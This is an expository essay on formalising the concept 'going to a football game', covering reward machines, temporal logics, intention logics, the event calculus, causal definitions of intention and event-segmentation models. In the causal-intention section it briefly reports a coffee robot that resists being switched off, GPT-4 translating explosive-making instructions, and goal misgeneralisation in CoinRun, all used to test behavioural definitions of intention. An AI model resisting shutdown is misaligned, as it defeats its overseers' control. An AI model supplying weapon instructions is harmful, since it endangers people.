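The machine fixes some faults of the toy score M from the first section. A spectator who visits the toilet and returns still gets 1, and somebody who comes in only to use the toilet gets 0. The cancelled trip and the afternoon on the sofa get the same score, but at one o'clock the machine was in the state *on the way* for the cancelled trip and *at home* for the afternoon on the sofa. This difference in state is a reasonable way to represent an unfinished outing.

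The machine still gives ½ to a fan who leaves two minutes early. Adding the proposition "the last five minutes have begun" and another state would fix this, and in general a modeller can keep making such additions. However, Toro Icarte and colleagues note that reward machines can't count without bound. No finite machine can check whether she watched more than half of a match of unlimited length, because it would have to keep track of how far the minutes watched are ahead of the minutes missed. This hardly matters for football, because matches end and a machine with more states could do the counting.

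### Computing a degree

*Signal temporal logic* applies the same operators to measured quantities that vary over time. A basic statement compares a quantity with a threshold, such as "her distance from her seat is at most 50 metres", and the operators carry time limits, so G₀,₉₀ means "throughout minutes 0 to 90". The logic also gives each history a *robustness value*, usually written ρ. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) lists the usual rules, which start with

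ρ(v ≤ ε) = ε − v,

where v is the measured quantity and ε the threshold. "Not" changes the sign, "and" takes the minimum, and "or" takes the maximum. "Always" works like a long "and", so it takes the minimum over the whole interval, and "eventually" takes the maximum. A positive result means that the history satisfies the formula, and a negative result means that it doesn't.

Let d(t) be the fan's distance from her seat in metres at minute t of play, not counting the half-time break. Her home is 8 kilometres away. The robustness value of the formula G₀,₉₀(d ≤ 50) is the lowest value of 50 − d(t) over the 90 minutes of play.

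| Afternoon | Greatest distance during play | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Stays near her seat throughout | 10 m | 40 |
| Goes to the toilet for two minutes | 60 m | −10 |
| Leaves two minutes before the end | 150 m | −100 |
| Left at half-time, home by the final whistle | 8,000 m | −7,950 |
| Stayed home | 8,000 m | −7,950 |

Leaving at half-time therefore scores as badly as never setting out, because the minimum depends only on the worst moment, and both women are on the same sofa at the final whistle. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) explains the value as roughly how far the signal could move before the verdict changes. This is useful for a robot that has to stay clear of a wall, but it isn't how people judge whether someone went to the football.

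We get better degrees from a different signal. Let w(t) be the number of minutes she has watched so far, and use the formula F₀,₉₀(w ≥ 60). Watching the whole match now gives 90 − 60 = 30, leaving two minutes early gives 28, leaving at half-time gives −15 and staying home gives −60. The order is right and the gaps look reasonable. But these degrees come mostly from the counter w, and the modeller had to choose both the counter and the 60. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) instead changes how degrees are calculated, averaging over time so that one bad moment doesn't determine the result. A plain average of "in the stands", with 1 for yes and 0 for no, gives ½ for leaving at half-time and returns us to M.

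### Where the propositions come from

Byrnes's claim was about concepts that are fuzzy, learned and time-extended. Computer science has handled the time-extended part for decades, since these languages can express order, parts, duration and alternatives, and the last language also expresses degrees. If his claim holds, it is because the concepts are also fuzzy and learned.

For example, the food delivery's score in the reward machine depends entirely on whether the labelling function outputs "watching" when she puts down a crate to see a corner kick. The label is already set to true or false when the machine receives it. We could add the proposition "she came to see the match", and the formula would handle it as easily as any other. But then the labelling function would have to determine her intention, and none of these languages contains a theory of what intentions are.

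Most research on reward machines has assumed that the labels are always right. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) calls this unrealistic in many real settings and gives the example of an agent that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. If it mistakes another mineral for gold, it sets off for the depot too early and fails. A single wrong label can put the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the task.

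### Learning the machine from unreliable labels

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) also studies an agent that isn't given the reward machine. The agent moves around a simulated office, where one task is to collect coffee and then go to a particular room. It starts with a list of possible propositions, and with sensors whose readings can be trusted with 100, 90 or 80 per cent confidence. In the main experiments, only the sensors for the first step are unreliable. The environment also signals, without error, whether the agent has completed the task or failed for good.

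A program that learns logical rules uses these records to search for a small machine that agrees with most of the outcomes. Requiring the machine to match every outcome would make it fit the sensor errors. The agent can't be sure which state the machine is in, so it keeps a probability for each state. If the machine predicts outcomes badly, the program searches again.

The agent learned to deliver coffee at every noise level and eventually did about as well as one with a handwritten machine, though it took longer. A neural network with a memory but no machine never solved the office tasks reliably. With sensors that were right 80 per cent of the time, agents did well at visiting up to three places in order, began to do worse at four, and did drastically worse at five.

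Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of a successful attempt with no sensor errors falls exponentially with the length of the task. In the simplest case, where each step has an 80 per cent chance of a correct reading, the chance that every reading is correct is 51 per cent for three steps and 33 per cent for five. Going to a match already involves five steps: buying a ticket, taking the train, passing through the turnstile, finding a seat and staying until the final whistle.

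Repeated readings can also mislead the agent. In one example, a sensor gives it 65 per cent confidence that it has found the coffee. The agent stays on the same square for two more steps and gets the same reading each time. Its confidence rises to 88 and then 96 per cent, although it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues found that the error made little difference in their experiments. It might matter more when a camera watches the same blurred figure in the stands for ninety minutes.

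A learner that prefers small machines can also leave out steps that later steps imply. If the agent can reach the room only by passing the coffee machine, the learner will leave coffee out, because "reached the room" already predicts success. In the football game, it would likewise drop *on the way*, because nobody watches from the stands without first travelling to the stadium. The smaller machine would still classify finished outings correctly, but it would no longer distinguish the fan on the train at one o'clock from the woman on the sofa, which was the main advantage of our machine over the formula. Parac and colleagues suggest that the learner could use counterexamples, sequences that the machine accepts but that can't happen in the environment. In our example, one such sequence would have someone watching from the stands without ever having left home.

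### From plain language to formulas

Modellers can now ask a language model to write a formula for them. *T3 Planner* (2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate instructions for a robot into signal temporal logic, and people who know the logic then check the translation's grammar and meaning. The instructions cover places to visit or avoid, deadlines, and the order of subtasks. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) replace free translation with a series of questions with fixed answers, so that a smaller model can do the translation on the robot itself. They report that the method also works for new propositions and time patterns.

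A robot can use a formula only if something connects the formula's propositions to what the robot observes. *Reward-Zero* (2026) lists "brittle grounding", where observations don't match the words, among the remaining problems with rewards derived from language. A language model can help by writing the labelling function as code. *ARM-FM* (2025) takes this approach, but it relies on the source code of the simulated world, which has no equivalent in a real stadium.

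*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) attempts both halves with one model, Gemma-4-31B, which can process text and images. The model first reads a set of task descriptions and proposes a shared list of propositions, then writes a reward machine for each task. In 114 of 120 attempts, the machine was equivalent to one written by an expert, and the other six were malformed. When the model started from the expert's propositions, all 120 were correct.

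The model then acts as the labelling function for images. In a simple grid of coloured shapes, 99.6 per cent of its labels were right. In a simulated scene with a robot arm, its accuracy was 99 per cent for whether a cube was in a drawer, 75 per cent for "the drawer is open" and 59 per cent for "the window is fully open". It did worst on this last label, which involves a matter of degree, even though Parac, Ardon and colleagues had told it that a partly open window doesn't count. The window was fully open in 36 per cent of the images, so always answering "no" would have been right 64 per cent of the time.

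These errors carried over to some of the robot's tasks:

| Task | Success with the model's labels | Success with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Visit three coloured triangles in order | 100% | 100% |
| Open the drawer and the window | 98% | 98% |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 73% | 72% |
| Close the drawer and the window, then lock both | 53% | 97% |

The second row is surprising, given how poor the window labels were. The robot keeps a probability for each state of the machine, taking into account how often each label is wrong and which events are physically possible. When the robot trusted every label instead, its success rate on that task was 59 per cent. But Parac, Ardon and colleagues needed some correctly labelled images to know the error rates. They also trained the robots with the expert's propositions and machines, so the success rates don't cover the whole process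 from a sentence to a finished task.

Splitting the work between a machine and a labeller helped. When the model estimated progress on the whole task from images, without a machine, the success rate for visiting the three triangles was at most 31 per cent. A single image doesn't show which triangles the robot has already visited, but the machine keeps track of this.

A language model could probably write a machine like the one above for the football game, and better models than Gemma-4-31B may well produce better labels. But all the labels in these experiments describe things a camera can show, such as a cube in a drawer or a ball disappearing when the agent picks it up. A photograph of the stands during a corner kick may show the woman with the ticket and the woman with the crates looking at the same ball. If the crates were in the picture, they would be a clue to why the second woman is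 there.

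## Formal theories of intention and of unfinished actions

Two of the six cases, the called-off match and the food delivery, depend on what the woman intended. Philosophers and computer scientists came to discuss plans while trying to define intention, and so did linguists while asking when it is true that somebody "was doing" something she never finished.

### Plans and persistent goals

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is more than a strong desire. The fan can want to see the game and also want to spend the afternoon in the garden. Once she intends to go to the game, she has settled the question and organises the rest of the day around it. Her plan is partial, because she decides to go before she has chosen a train, and she then has to work out how to get there. She generally doesn't reconsider the plan along the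 way. She also rules out options that conflict with it, so she won't promise to help a friend move a wardrobe at three o'clock.

There are good reasons to resist reconsidering an intention. Experiments described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* suggest that people value a reward more as it gets closer, so a small reward close at hand can seem better than a bigger one later. At breakfast the fan prefers the match to a nap, but at noon, with the sofa next to her, she may prefer the nap, which she will regret by five. The same entry discusses the philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman's example of writing a good book. No single moment of work is necessary, and the author would often rather do something else, but an author who gives in every time never writes the book. Watching a match is similar, since the fan can miss any one minute and still have been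 to the game.

Two computer scientists, Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, turned parts of Bratman's theory into logic. They describe a person by the worlds that are compatible with her beliefs and, among these, the worlds she has chosen to aim for. She has p as a goal if p is true in all her chosen worlds. She has p as a *persistent goal* if three conditions hold:

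1. She believes that p is not true now.
2. She has the goal that p will be true later.
3. She keeps this goal at least until she believes that p has come true, or that it never will.

An agent *intends* to do an action if she has the persistent goal of doing it and of believing, just beforehand, that she is about to do it. The belief condition excludes accidents. A fan who falls asleep on the wrong train and ends up at the stadium by accident may get what she wanted, but not in the way she intended.

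This works well for the called-off match. At one o'clock the fan hasn't seen the match, aims to see it and would keep trying if her train broke down. When she hears the news, she believes she will never see it, so condition 3 lets her drop the goal and get off at the next station. Cohen and Levesque also wanted to capture how intentions filter options. *Intention Is Choice With Commitment* gives the example of a cook with a single egg, who can want both to hard-boil it and to make an omelette but can't rationally intend both.

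The case of the woman delivering food is harder. She knows the delivery will put her inside the stadium during the match. Since her chosen worlds all fit her beliefs, she is inside the stadium in every one of them, so being inside is one of her goals. Cohen and Levesque's answer relies on condition 3. Suppose the kitchen offers to collect the crates at the gate. She stops aiming to be inside, although she hasn't been inside yet and had no reason to think she never would be. The goal therefore wasn't persistent, and she didn't intend to be inside.

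Cohen and Levesque say only that agents *can* avoid intending the side effects they foresee, because condition 3, read literally, depends on what happens later. On an ordinary Saturday, nobody makes the offer, and she keeps the goal of being inside until she achieves it. All three conditions then hold, so by this definition she intended to be inside. But her reasons are the same on both Saturdays, so her intention shouldn't depend on whether the kitchen phones her.

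Leaving at half-time causes another difficulty. The fan hasn't seen the whole match and doesn't think that doing so is impossible, so if her goal were persistent, she would stay however cold she got. Cohen and Levesque also allow intentions that are relative to other beliefs and goals. The fan might intend to see the whole match as long as she is warm enough, in which case she can drop the intention when she gets too cold.

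In 1991, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff proposed a different logic, which treats intention as a primitive operator. *Intention is commitment with expectation* contrasts this approach with logics that define intention in terms of simpler notions, as Cohen and Levesque do. In Rao and Georgeff's *belief-desire-intention* logic, a person has one set of worlds for what she believes, another for her goals and a third for what she intends. Each world is a tree in which the future branches, so one can distinguish what she will do from what she could do. The intention worlds may include some that she doesn't believe possible. The delivery woman can therefore believe that delivering means being inside, and intend to deliver, without intending to be inside, whether or not the kitchen calls. But the logic only permits this combination. It provides no test for which consequences she intends, so the modeller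 has to stipulate them.

Rao and Georgeff also separated intention from the policy for giving it up. A *blindly* committed agent keeps an intention until she believes she has achieved it, so the fan would ride on to the stadium and sit on the steps. A *single-minded* agent also gives up when she believes that success is impossible, so she gets off the train. An *open-minded* agent gives up when she no longer has the goal, so she can leave at half-time because she is cold. Software designers have used the approach heavily, and *Intentionality*, a set of lecture slides, lists architectures and programming languages based on it. Many programs built this way choose from a library of ready-made plans, which are much like the methods of a hierarchical task network.

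These logics all represent "she sees the match" as a single symbol, as temporal logic does, and whoever builds the model has to specify which afternoons make it true.

### When "was doing" doesn't imply "did"

If Sam was pushing a cart, then Sam pushed a cart, but if Sam was building a house, it doesn't follow that Sam built one. Linguists call this difference the *imperfective paradox*, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tense and Aspect* (2014) notes that it isn't literally a paradox. Pushing a cart is an *activity*, which has no built-in end, while building a house is an *accomplishment*, which does. "She was going to the game" is like "Sam was building a house" in this respect, because it was true while she was on the train, even though she never got to the game.

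The linguist Manfred Krifka connected this with nouns. Any part of some wine is wine, but part of a bottle of wine isn't a bottle of wine. Similarly, any long enough part of watching football is watching football, but watching half a match isn't watching the match. This explains why a woman who leaves at half-time watched football but didn't watch the match. It doesn't determine whether she went to the game, though most people would say she did.

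David Dowty proposed the most influential account in 1979. He used *inertia worlds*, which are exactly like the real world up to a certain time and afterwards develop as similarly to it as possible. In simplified form,

The sentence "she was doing A" is true of an interval I if, in every inertia world, she does A over a longer interval that includes I and continues after it.

At one o'clock, when she is on the train, the inertia worlds are those in which the train keeps running, the match kicks off and she watches it. "She was going to the game" is therefore true. It doesn't follow that she went, because the real world need not be an inertia world.

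Many linguists read inertia as the normal course of events, but this reading has a well-known problem. Suppose John is crossing the street and a truck that can no longer stop is a few centimetres away from him. In the normal course of events he will never reach the other side, so this reading implies that he isn't crossing the street, which is plainly wrong. The same problem arises for the football fan if the league privately decides at a quarter to one to call off the match and announces it half an hour later. By one o'clock no normal future includes a match, yet people would still say that the fan, on the train with her scarf and ticket, was going to the game. Defenders of Dowty can reply that the objection depends on an informal reading of "inertia", but they would then need to give a more exact one.

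Terence Parsons avoided alternative worlds by letting an event *hold*, meaning that it is in progress, without ever *culminating*. The fan's outing held at one o'clock and never culminated. The theory is simple, but Parsons's analysis of "Mary was drawing a circle" implies that there is a circle she was drawing, so he has to accept incomplete circles. An outing to a cancelled match is stranger, because nobody had played even an incomplete match. Parsons also gave no axioms for holding or culminating and left the difference between them to intuition.

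More recent work comes closer to matching events against a plan. The linguist Nadathur gives two requirements for "is doing A" when A has a built-in end. The speaker must know of a realistic strategy for completing A, and what is happening must match that strategy and make progress towards the end. In one of Nadathur's examples, Maya is digging a hole and intends to tunnel through the earth. Maya can say "I am digging a hole to China", but the same claim sounds odd or false from another speaker, Meena. Similarly, a league official who already knows about the cancellation might hesitate to say that the fan is going to the game, and prefer "she thinks she's going to the game". Bar-Asher-Siegal's *Aiming at culmination* applies causal models to the paradox, using the example of Mahler, who died while writing a tenth symphony. In an account of this type, an action is in progress when some of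 the conditions on a path to its completion are in place and others aren't yet, even if the action is never completed.

Plans also help explain how we talk about the future. In English we can say "the team plays tomorrow", but "the team wins tomorrow" is odd unless somebody has fixed the match. Copley (2008), in *The plan's the thing*, argues that such sentences rely on a plan. Somebody, whom she calls the director, must be able to make the event happen and be committed to it. The director needn't be the subject of the sentence. When the fan says at breakfast "the match kicks off at three", she relies on the league's plan, and when she says "I'm going to the game this afternoon", she relies on her own plan as well. The league gives up its plan before she gives up hers, so for some minutes on the train she is carrying out a plan that depends on one the league has already abandoned.

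### The called-off match in the event calculus

*The Proper Treatment of Events* (2005), by Michiel van Lambalgen and Fritz Hamm, contains the most complete formal treatment of unfinished actions in this literature. It uses the *event calculus*, a logic that AI researchers developed for reasoning about time and change. According to Blackburn's (2007) review, the book combines a modified version of this calculus with constraint logic programming, which computes what follows from a set of rules.

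The calculus distinguishes *events*, such as setting out, from *fluents*, which are properties that can start and stop holding. An event can initiate a fluent or terminate it. One of the main axioms is

Happens(e, t) ∧ Initiates(e, f, t) ∧ t < t′ ∧ ¬Clipped(t, f, t′) → HoldsAt(f, t′).

If an event e initiates a fluent f at time t, and nothing interrupts f between t and t′, then f still holds at t′. Another axiom deals with gradual change, such as the increase in the distance a runner has covered. Trajectory(f₁, t, f₂, d) means that if f₁ holds throughout the d minutes after t, f₂ holds at the end of them.

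These axioms aren't enough by themselves. In a standard example, Vincent loads a gun, smokes a cigarette and shoots Fred. Ordinary logic doesn't let us conclude that Fred dies, because the gun might have become unloaded while Vincent was smoking. Van Lambalgen and Hamm solve this with *closed-world* reasoning, which means assuming that nothing happened except what the rules mention or imply. A new fact can cancel conclusions reached this way.

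An earlier paper contains a good template. Hamm and van Lambalgen, in *Event Calculus, Nominalisation, and the Progressive*, write out rules for John crossing a street and prove that, barring unforeseen circumstances, he reaches the other side. They then add a truck. Here are similar rules for the football game, with a journey that takes an hour:

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Initially(progress(0)), Initially(match-on) | At first she has made no progress, and the match is on |
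| Happens(set-out, 12:30) | She sets out at half past twelve |
| Initiates(set-out, going, t) | When she sets out, she starts going to the game |
| Releases(set-out, progress(x), t) | From then on, her progress can change |
| HoldsAt(progress(x), t) → Trajectory(going, t, progress(x + d), d) | Each minute of going adds a minute of progress |
| HoldsAt(going, t) ∧ HoldsAt(progress(60), t) → Happens(arrive, t) | After sixty minutes she arrives |
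| Initiates(arrive, in-stands, t), Terminates(arrive, going, t) | On arrival the journey ends and she is in the stands |
| HoldsAt(match-on, 3:00) → Happens(kick-off, 3:00) | If the match is still on at three, it kicks off |
| HoldsAt(in-stands, t) → Initiates(kick-off, watching, t) | If she is in the stands at kick-off, she starts watching |
| HoldsAt(match-on, 4:45) → Happens(whistle, 4:45) | If the match is still on at a quarter to five, it ends then |
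| HoldsAt(watching, t) → Initiates(whistle, attended, t) | If she is watching at the final whistle, she has attended |

On a normal Saturday, *going* starts at 12:30. Nothing in the rules interrupts it, so her progress reaches 60 at 1:30 and she arrives. Nothing has ended *match-on* either, so the match kicks off at 3:00 and she starts watching. At 4:45 the whistle initiates *attended*. The rules work as a default plan because they lead to the goal unless somebody adds an obstacle.

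Now let the league call off the match at ten past one and the fan hear about it five minutes later. We add four facts:

- Happens(call-off, 1:10)
- Terminates(call-off, match-on, t)
- Happens(hear-news, 1:15)
- Terminates(hear-news, going, t)

*Match-on* ends at ten past one, so there is no kick-off. *Going* ends at a quarter past one, when her progress is 45, so she never arrives. *Attended* can no longer be derived, so closed-world reasoning makes it false. But *going* still held from 12:30 to 1:15. "She was going to the game" is therefore true at one o'clock and "she went to the game" is false, as they should be. The woman on the sofa has no *set-out* event, so *going* never holds for her.

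The event calculus can handle the private decision that caused trouble for Dowty. If the league cancels at 12:45 and the news arrives at 1:15 as before, it no longer follows that she will attend, but *going* still holds at 1:00 because the league's decision doesn't terminate it. Whether she is going and whether she will get there are separate facts in the event calculus, and only the second depends on the league.

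The delivery woman needs her own set of rules, which start with loading the van and end with crates in the kitchen. Someone who knows which rules apply to which woman can tell the two apart, but the calculus has no test for which rules apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the solution to the paradox builds the agent's goal or intention into the system from the start. The modeller uses the fluent *going* rather than *travelling* because he or she has already decided what the journey is for.

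The event calculus also has trouble representing partial attendance. If she leaves at half-time, at a quarter to four, *attended* never starts to hold. If we let kick-off initiate *attended* instead, leaving at half-time counts as fully attending, and so does leaving after a minute. We could add a fluent for the number of minutes she has watched, which would record 45, but no rule converts this number into how well the afternoon fits the concept. A modeller also has to write the whole table by hand, whereas people seem to learn comparable sequences, which psychologists call event schemas, from experience.

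### Intention as the reason for an action

The event calculus has no test for what a journey is for, and work on causal models addresses this gap. A causal model is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on others. People can use it to work out what would happen if they set one variable directly. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use such models to define what an agent is trying to affect. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

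The idea is to give the agent what she might be after for free, and check whether she would still bother to act. Suppose she performs action a. She intends to affect a set of variables O if two conditions hold:

1. For some alternative a′, E[u; a] ≤ E[u; a′, with O set to the values it would have had under a].
2. No smaller part of O is enough to make condition 1 true.

She also intends to affect each variable in O. Condition 2 excludes side effects, since without it one could add any irrelevant variable to the set.

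Suppose the spectator values seeing the match at 10 points and counts the journey as a loss of 4. The delivery woman values her pay at 10 and the glimpses of football at 1, and she also counts her trip as a loss of 4. Each could instead stay at home.

| | Spectator | Delivery woman |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the stadium | 6 | 7 |
| Stays home | 0 | 0 |
| Stays home but sees the football anyway | 10 | 1 |
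| Stays home but the food arrives and she gets paid anyway | 0 | 10 |

The spectator would rather stay at home if she could see the match without going, so she intends to see it. The delivery woman wouldn't stay at home just because she could glimpse some football there, but she would if she were paid anyway. She intends to deliver the food, and seeing the football is a side effect. The definition depends on what each woman would prefer, not on what happens later, so it can be applied before the kitchen rings. The two women can have different intentions even if they make identical movements.

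People often have several reasons for an action. Suppose another fan values the match at 4, her friends' company at 4 and the singing at 3, and the drawbacks of going at −5. Going is then worth 6 to her. Getting any one of the three goods at home wouldn't make staying there as good as going, but getting any two would, so each belongs to some smallest sufficient set. She therefore intends all three, but not the cold feet. The model predicts that she would choose a headset that supplied the match and her friends' company without the drawbacks, since it would be worth 8 to her. It doesn't determine whether using the headset counts as going to the game, which is a question about the concept rather than her reasons.

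Which outcomes an agent intends can depend on which alternatives the modeller includes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job with the same pay that would please his parents, he intends only to impress her, because he would earn the money either way. They defend this flexibility, and people do talk this way. But the modeller has to choose the alternatives, and a fan at a match will seem to have different intentions if the alternative was another match than if it was gardening.

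*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines the definition to identify which particular outcomes an agent intends. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death, even if the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had a further definition for this, which roughly requires an intended outcome to be the best one possible. Ward and colleagues show that it can go wrong with a system that recommends videos to maximise viewing time. The best outcome for the system is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't influence. Under the older definition, the system intends the user to watch only in this case. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the opposite, more sensible result, because it implies that an agent can intentionally cause only what it believes it can affect.

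They do this by assessing each outcome *in a setting*, which fixes everything left to chance. The fan's policy is to take the train and turn back if the league calls off the match. In settings where the match takes place, she intentionally causes herself to see it. In the setting where it is called off, she would miss it whatever she did, so she doesn't intentionally cause anything about seeing it. The definition therefore misses the purpose of her journey if we apply it only to the Saturday that happened, when the match was called off. As with Cartesian frames, we have to look at what the same policy does when the match goes ahead, but the definition gives us a principled way to find out what the trip was for.

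The definition also covers the steps towards a goal. In Ward and colleagues' example, a robot that fetches coffee intentionally gets the beans, runs the espresso machine and resists anybody who tries to switch it off, since it could skip any of these steps if the result were guaranteed. Likewise, the fan intends to buy the ticket and catch the train. The definition captures some of what Byrnes meant by a bundle, because it sorts the parts of an outing into the goal, the means and the side effects.

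### Tests on trained systems

Nobody can read the causal model or the utility function of a trained AI system directly, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that uses only behaviour. Under this definition, an outcome was part of the system's reason for acting if the system changes what it does when that outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that acts optimally under every possible intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

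They apply this to earlier experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not, on its own, its reason for running to the right. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by this test it did intend to get the coin.

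The called-off match is a similar experiment on the fan. On every earlier Saturday, reaching the stadium also meant seeing a match, so an observer couldn't tell which she wanted. If she only wanted to reach the stadium, she would stay on the train even with no match to see. She gets off, which suggests that she wanted to see a match.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues infer that GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance there. In a game where GPT-4 had to make the user say "banana", it stopped hinting once the user said the word, but continued if the user said "apple".

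A third dialogue shows that the test can easily mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. It is much more likely that the extra sentence made the request look dangerous. A sentence added to guarantee an outcome also changes the request the model responds to, and the ambulance dialogue has the same weakness. These few conversations with one old model illustrate how the test could be run, but they are weak evidence about what language models intend.

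Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an outcome is either intended or not. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness as a number between 0 and 1, but they don't define intention that way. One could try to measure intention by how much a single outcome contributes to the difference in value between going and staying. For the fan with three reasons, the game contributes 4 of the 6 points. But this measures how strongly the game motivates her. Somebody who cares only about her friends may still have been to the game in the fullest sense, so this isn't the match score that Byrnes had in mind.

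Learning is a bigger difficulty. Ward and colleagues criticise belief-desire-intention frameworks for not combining easily with statistical learning, and their own definition applies to systems whose behaviour is entirely learned. But the experimenter still chooses the variables, and Ward and colleagues assume that the observer and the agent share a description of the environment. The CoinRun test was possible because "gets the coin" is an event in the game's code, which a researcher can bring about by moving one object. To run the same test with "goes to the game", an experimenter would have to guarantee that outcome in some other way and see whether the fan still set out. She could do this only if she already knew what counts as going.

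## How people recognise events, and models of it

People know what counts as going to a football game well enough to agree in most cases, and Byrnes took this ability as proof that the problem has a solution. Psychologists have studied how people recognise events since the 1970s, and a few have built mathematical models that learn to recognise them.

### Scripts

The computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson proposed in *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977) that people store a *script* for each familiar kind of situation. Their main example, a script for eating in a restaurant, has roles (customer, waiter, cook), props (menu, bill), entry conditions (the customer is hungry and has money), a sequence of scenes (entering, ordering, eating, leaving) and results (the customer is full and has less money). A script for going to a football match would cover most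 of the bundle Byrnes described. It would have roles (spectators, stewards), props (ticket, scarf), an entry condition (a match is due to take place), scenes (the journey, ninety minutes in the stands) and a result (the fan knows the score).

Scripts explain how people fill gaps in a story. *Structured Event Memory* (Franklin, Norman and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments from 1979 in which readers remembered details that a story did not mention but that fitted the usual course of events. The more similar stories they had read, the more often they made this mistake. For example, someone who reads that a fan went to the game and came home hoarse may later remember reading that she sang.

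But somebody had to write each fixed script, and a program that expected the scenes in a set order had trouble when they came in a different one. Real activities vary a good deal in order and timing. *Modeling human activity comprehension at human scale* (Nguyen, Bezdek and colleagues, 2024) compared recordings of people getting ready in a bathroom and found that face-washing and flossing came at different points and took different lengths of time. Separate scripts also can't share the scenes they have in common, such as queuing at a turnstile, which is much the same at a concert as elsewhere. Schank revised the theory in *Dynamic Memory* (1982), partly because people mix up their memories of visits to the doctor and the dentist, which suggested that they store one waiting-room scene and use it for both.

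Later researchers tried to learn scripts from text by counting which events occur together, such as a robber stealing money and a teller calling the police in a bank robbery. *Event Representations with Tensor-based Compositions* (2017) replaces the counts with learned vectors, and builds a script by starting from one event and collecting its nearest neighbours. With these methods, nobody has to write the scripts by hand, but a list of events that tend to go together still doesn't determine how well a particular afternoon fits the script.

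### Good and poor examples

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed in the 1970s that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. They rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they confirm more quickly that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis (1975) found that the best examples share the most features with other members of the category. On this view, an outing with friends, a scarf, a pie and a full match is a very good example of going to the game, and the same outing without the pie is a slightly worse one.

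Such ratings are unsuitable as the match score, because a poor example of a category can still be a full member. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman (1983) found that people rate some odd numbers as better examples of odd numbers than others, even though they know that every whole number is either odd or not. The woman who left at half-time may be a poor example of somebody who went to the game, but she still went. An AI that picked outings by how typical they were would always choose one that included the pie, even though going to the game doesn't require it.

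Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978) asked people twice, some weeks apart, whether various things belonged to various categories. In unclear cases, people disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers. There may therefore be no stable human judgment about the headset for a formalism to reproduce.

### Where one event ends and the next begins

Before people can classify an event, they have to pick it out from everything else that happens. Psychologists study this by showing people a film and asking them to press a button whenever one meaningful unit of activity ends and another begins.

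In a 2006 study, Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues used films of one person doing an everyday task, shot from a fixed camera without cuts. Franklin and colleagues later reanalysed the data. In a film about washing dishes, 43.8 per cent of viewers marked a boundary in the second when the actor reached the sink, 29.2 per cent when the actor opened the dishwasher and 27.1 per cent when the tap went on. The average correlation between each viewer's marks and the share of the whole group that marked each second was 0.29. Random marks would average about zero, so people agree on the exact second more than chance would predict, but only modestly.

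According to *event segmentation theory*, which Zacks helped to develop, people keep a model of the current event in mind and use it to predict what comes next. When the predictions fail, they perceive a boundary and update the model. *How the brain segments experience* notes that people also mark boundaries when the place, the time, the characters or someone's goal changes. When the league calls off the match, the fan on the train has two reasons to perceive a boundary, because her predictions fail and her goal changes.

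Some evidence from brain scans suggests that people represent whole activities at a level close to scripts. In a 2018 experiment that Franklin and colleagues describe, people watched films or listened to stories that followed a common script, such as ordering food in a restaurant, but differed in actors and genre. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, strongly predicted which script a story followed, whether people had seen it or heard it.

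### Structured Event Memory

Franklin and colleagues turned these ideas into a model that learns event types from experience and finds the boundaries itself. Its input is a series of *scenes*, descriptions of the situation at each moment, in the form of vectors (lists of numbers). A scene can include who is doing what to whom. "Dog chases cat" becomes

x = dog ⊛ agent + chase ⊛ verb + cat ⊛ patient,

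where ⊛ is an operation that combines two vectors into one of the same length. "Cat chases dog" gives a different vector, while scenes with similar contents get similar ones.

Each event type e has its own function f_e, which predicts the next scene from the scenes so far. In most of the simulations f_e is a small neural network with a memory for earlier inputs. The model treats differences between the predicted and actual scenes as random noise with variance σ², so in simplified form

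log P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ, e) = −‖xₙ₊₁ − f_e(x₁, …, xₙ)‖² / 2σ² + constant.

The double bars stand for the distance between the two vectors. A type that predicts well gets a high probability. "Going to the game" is then a learned expectation about how one moment of such an outing leads to the next.

The model also has to decide how many types there are. Before it looks at scene n, it gives each type a weight:

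- an old type k gets C_k, plus λ if the previous scene also belonged to k;
- a new type gets α.

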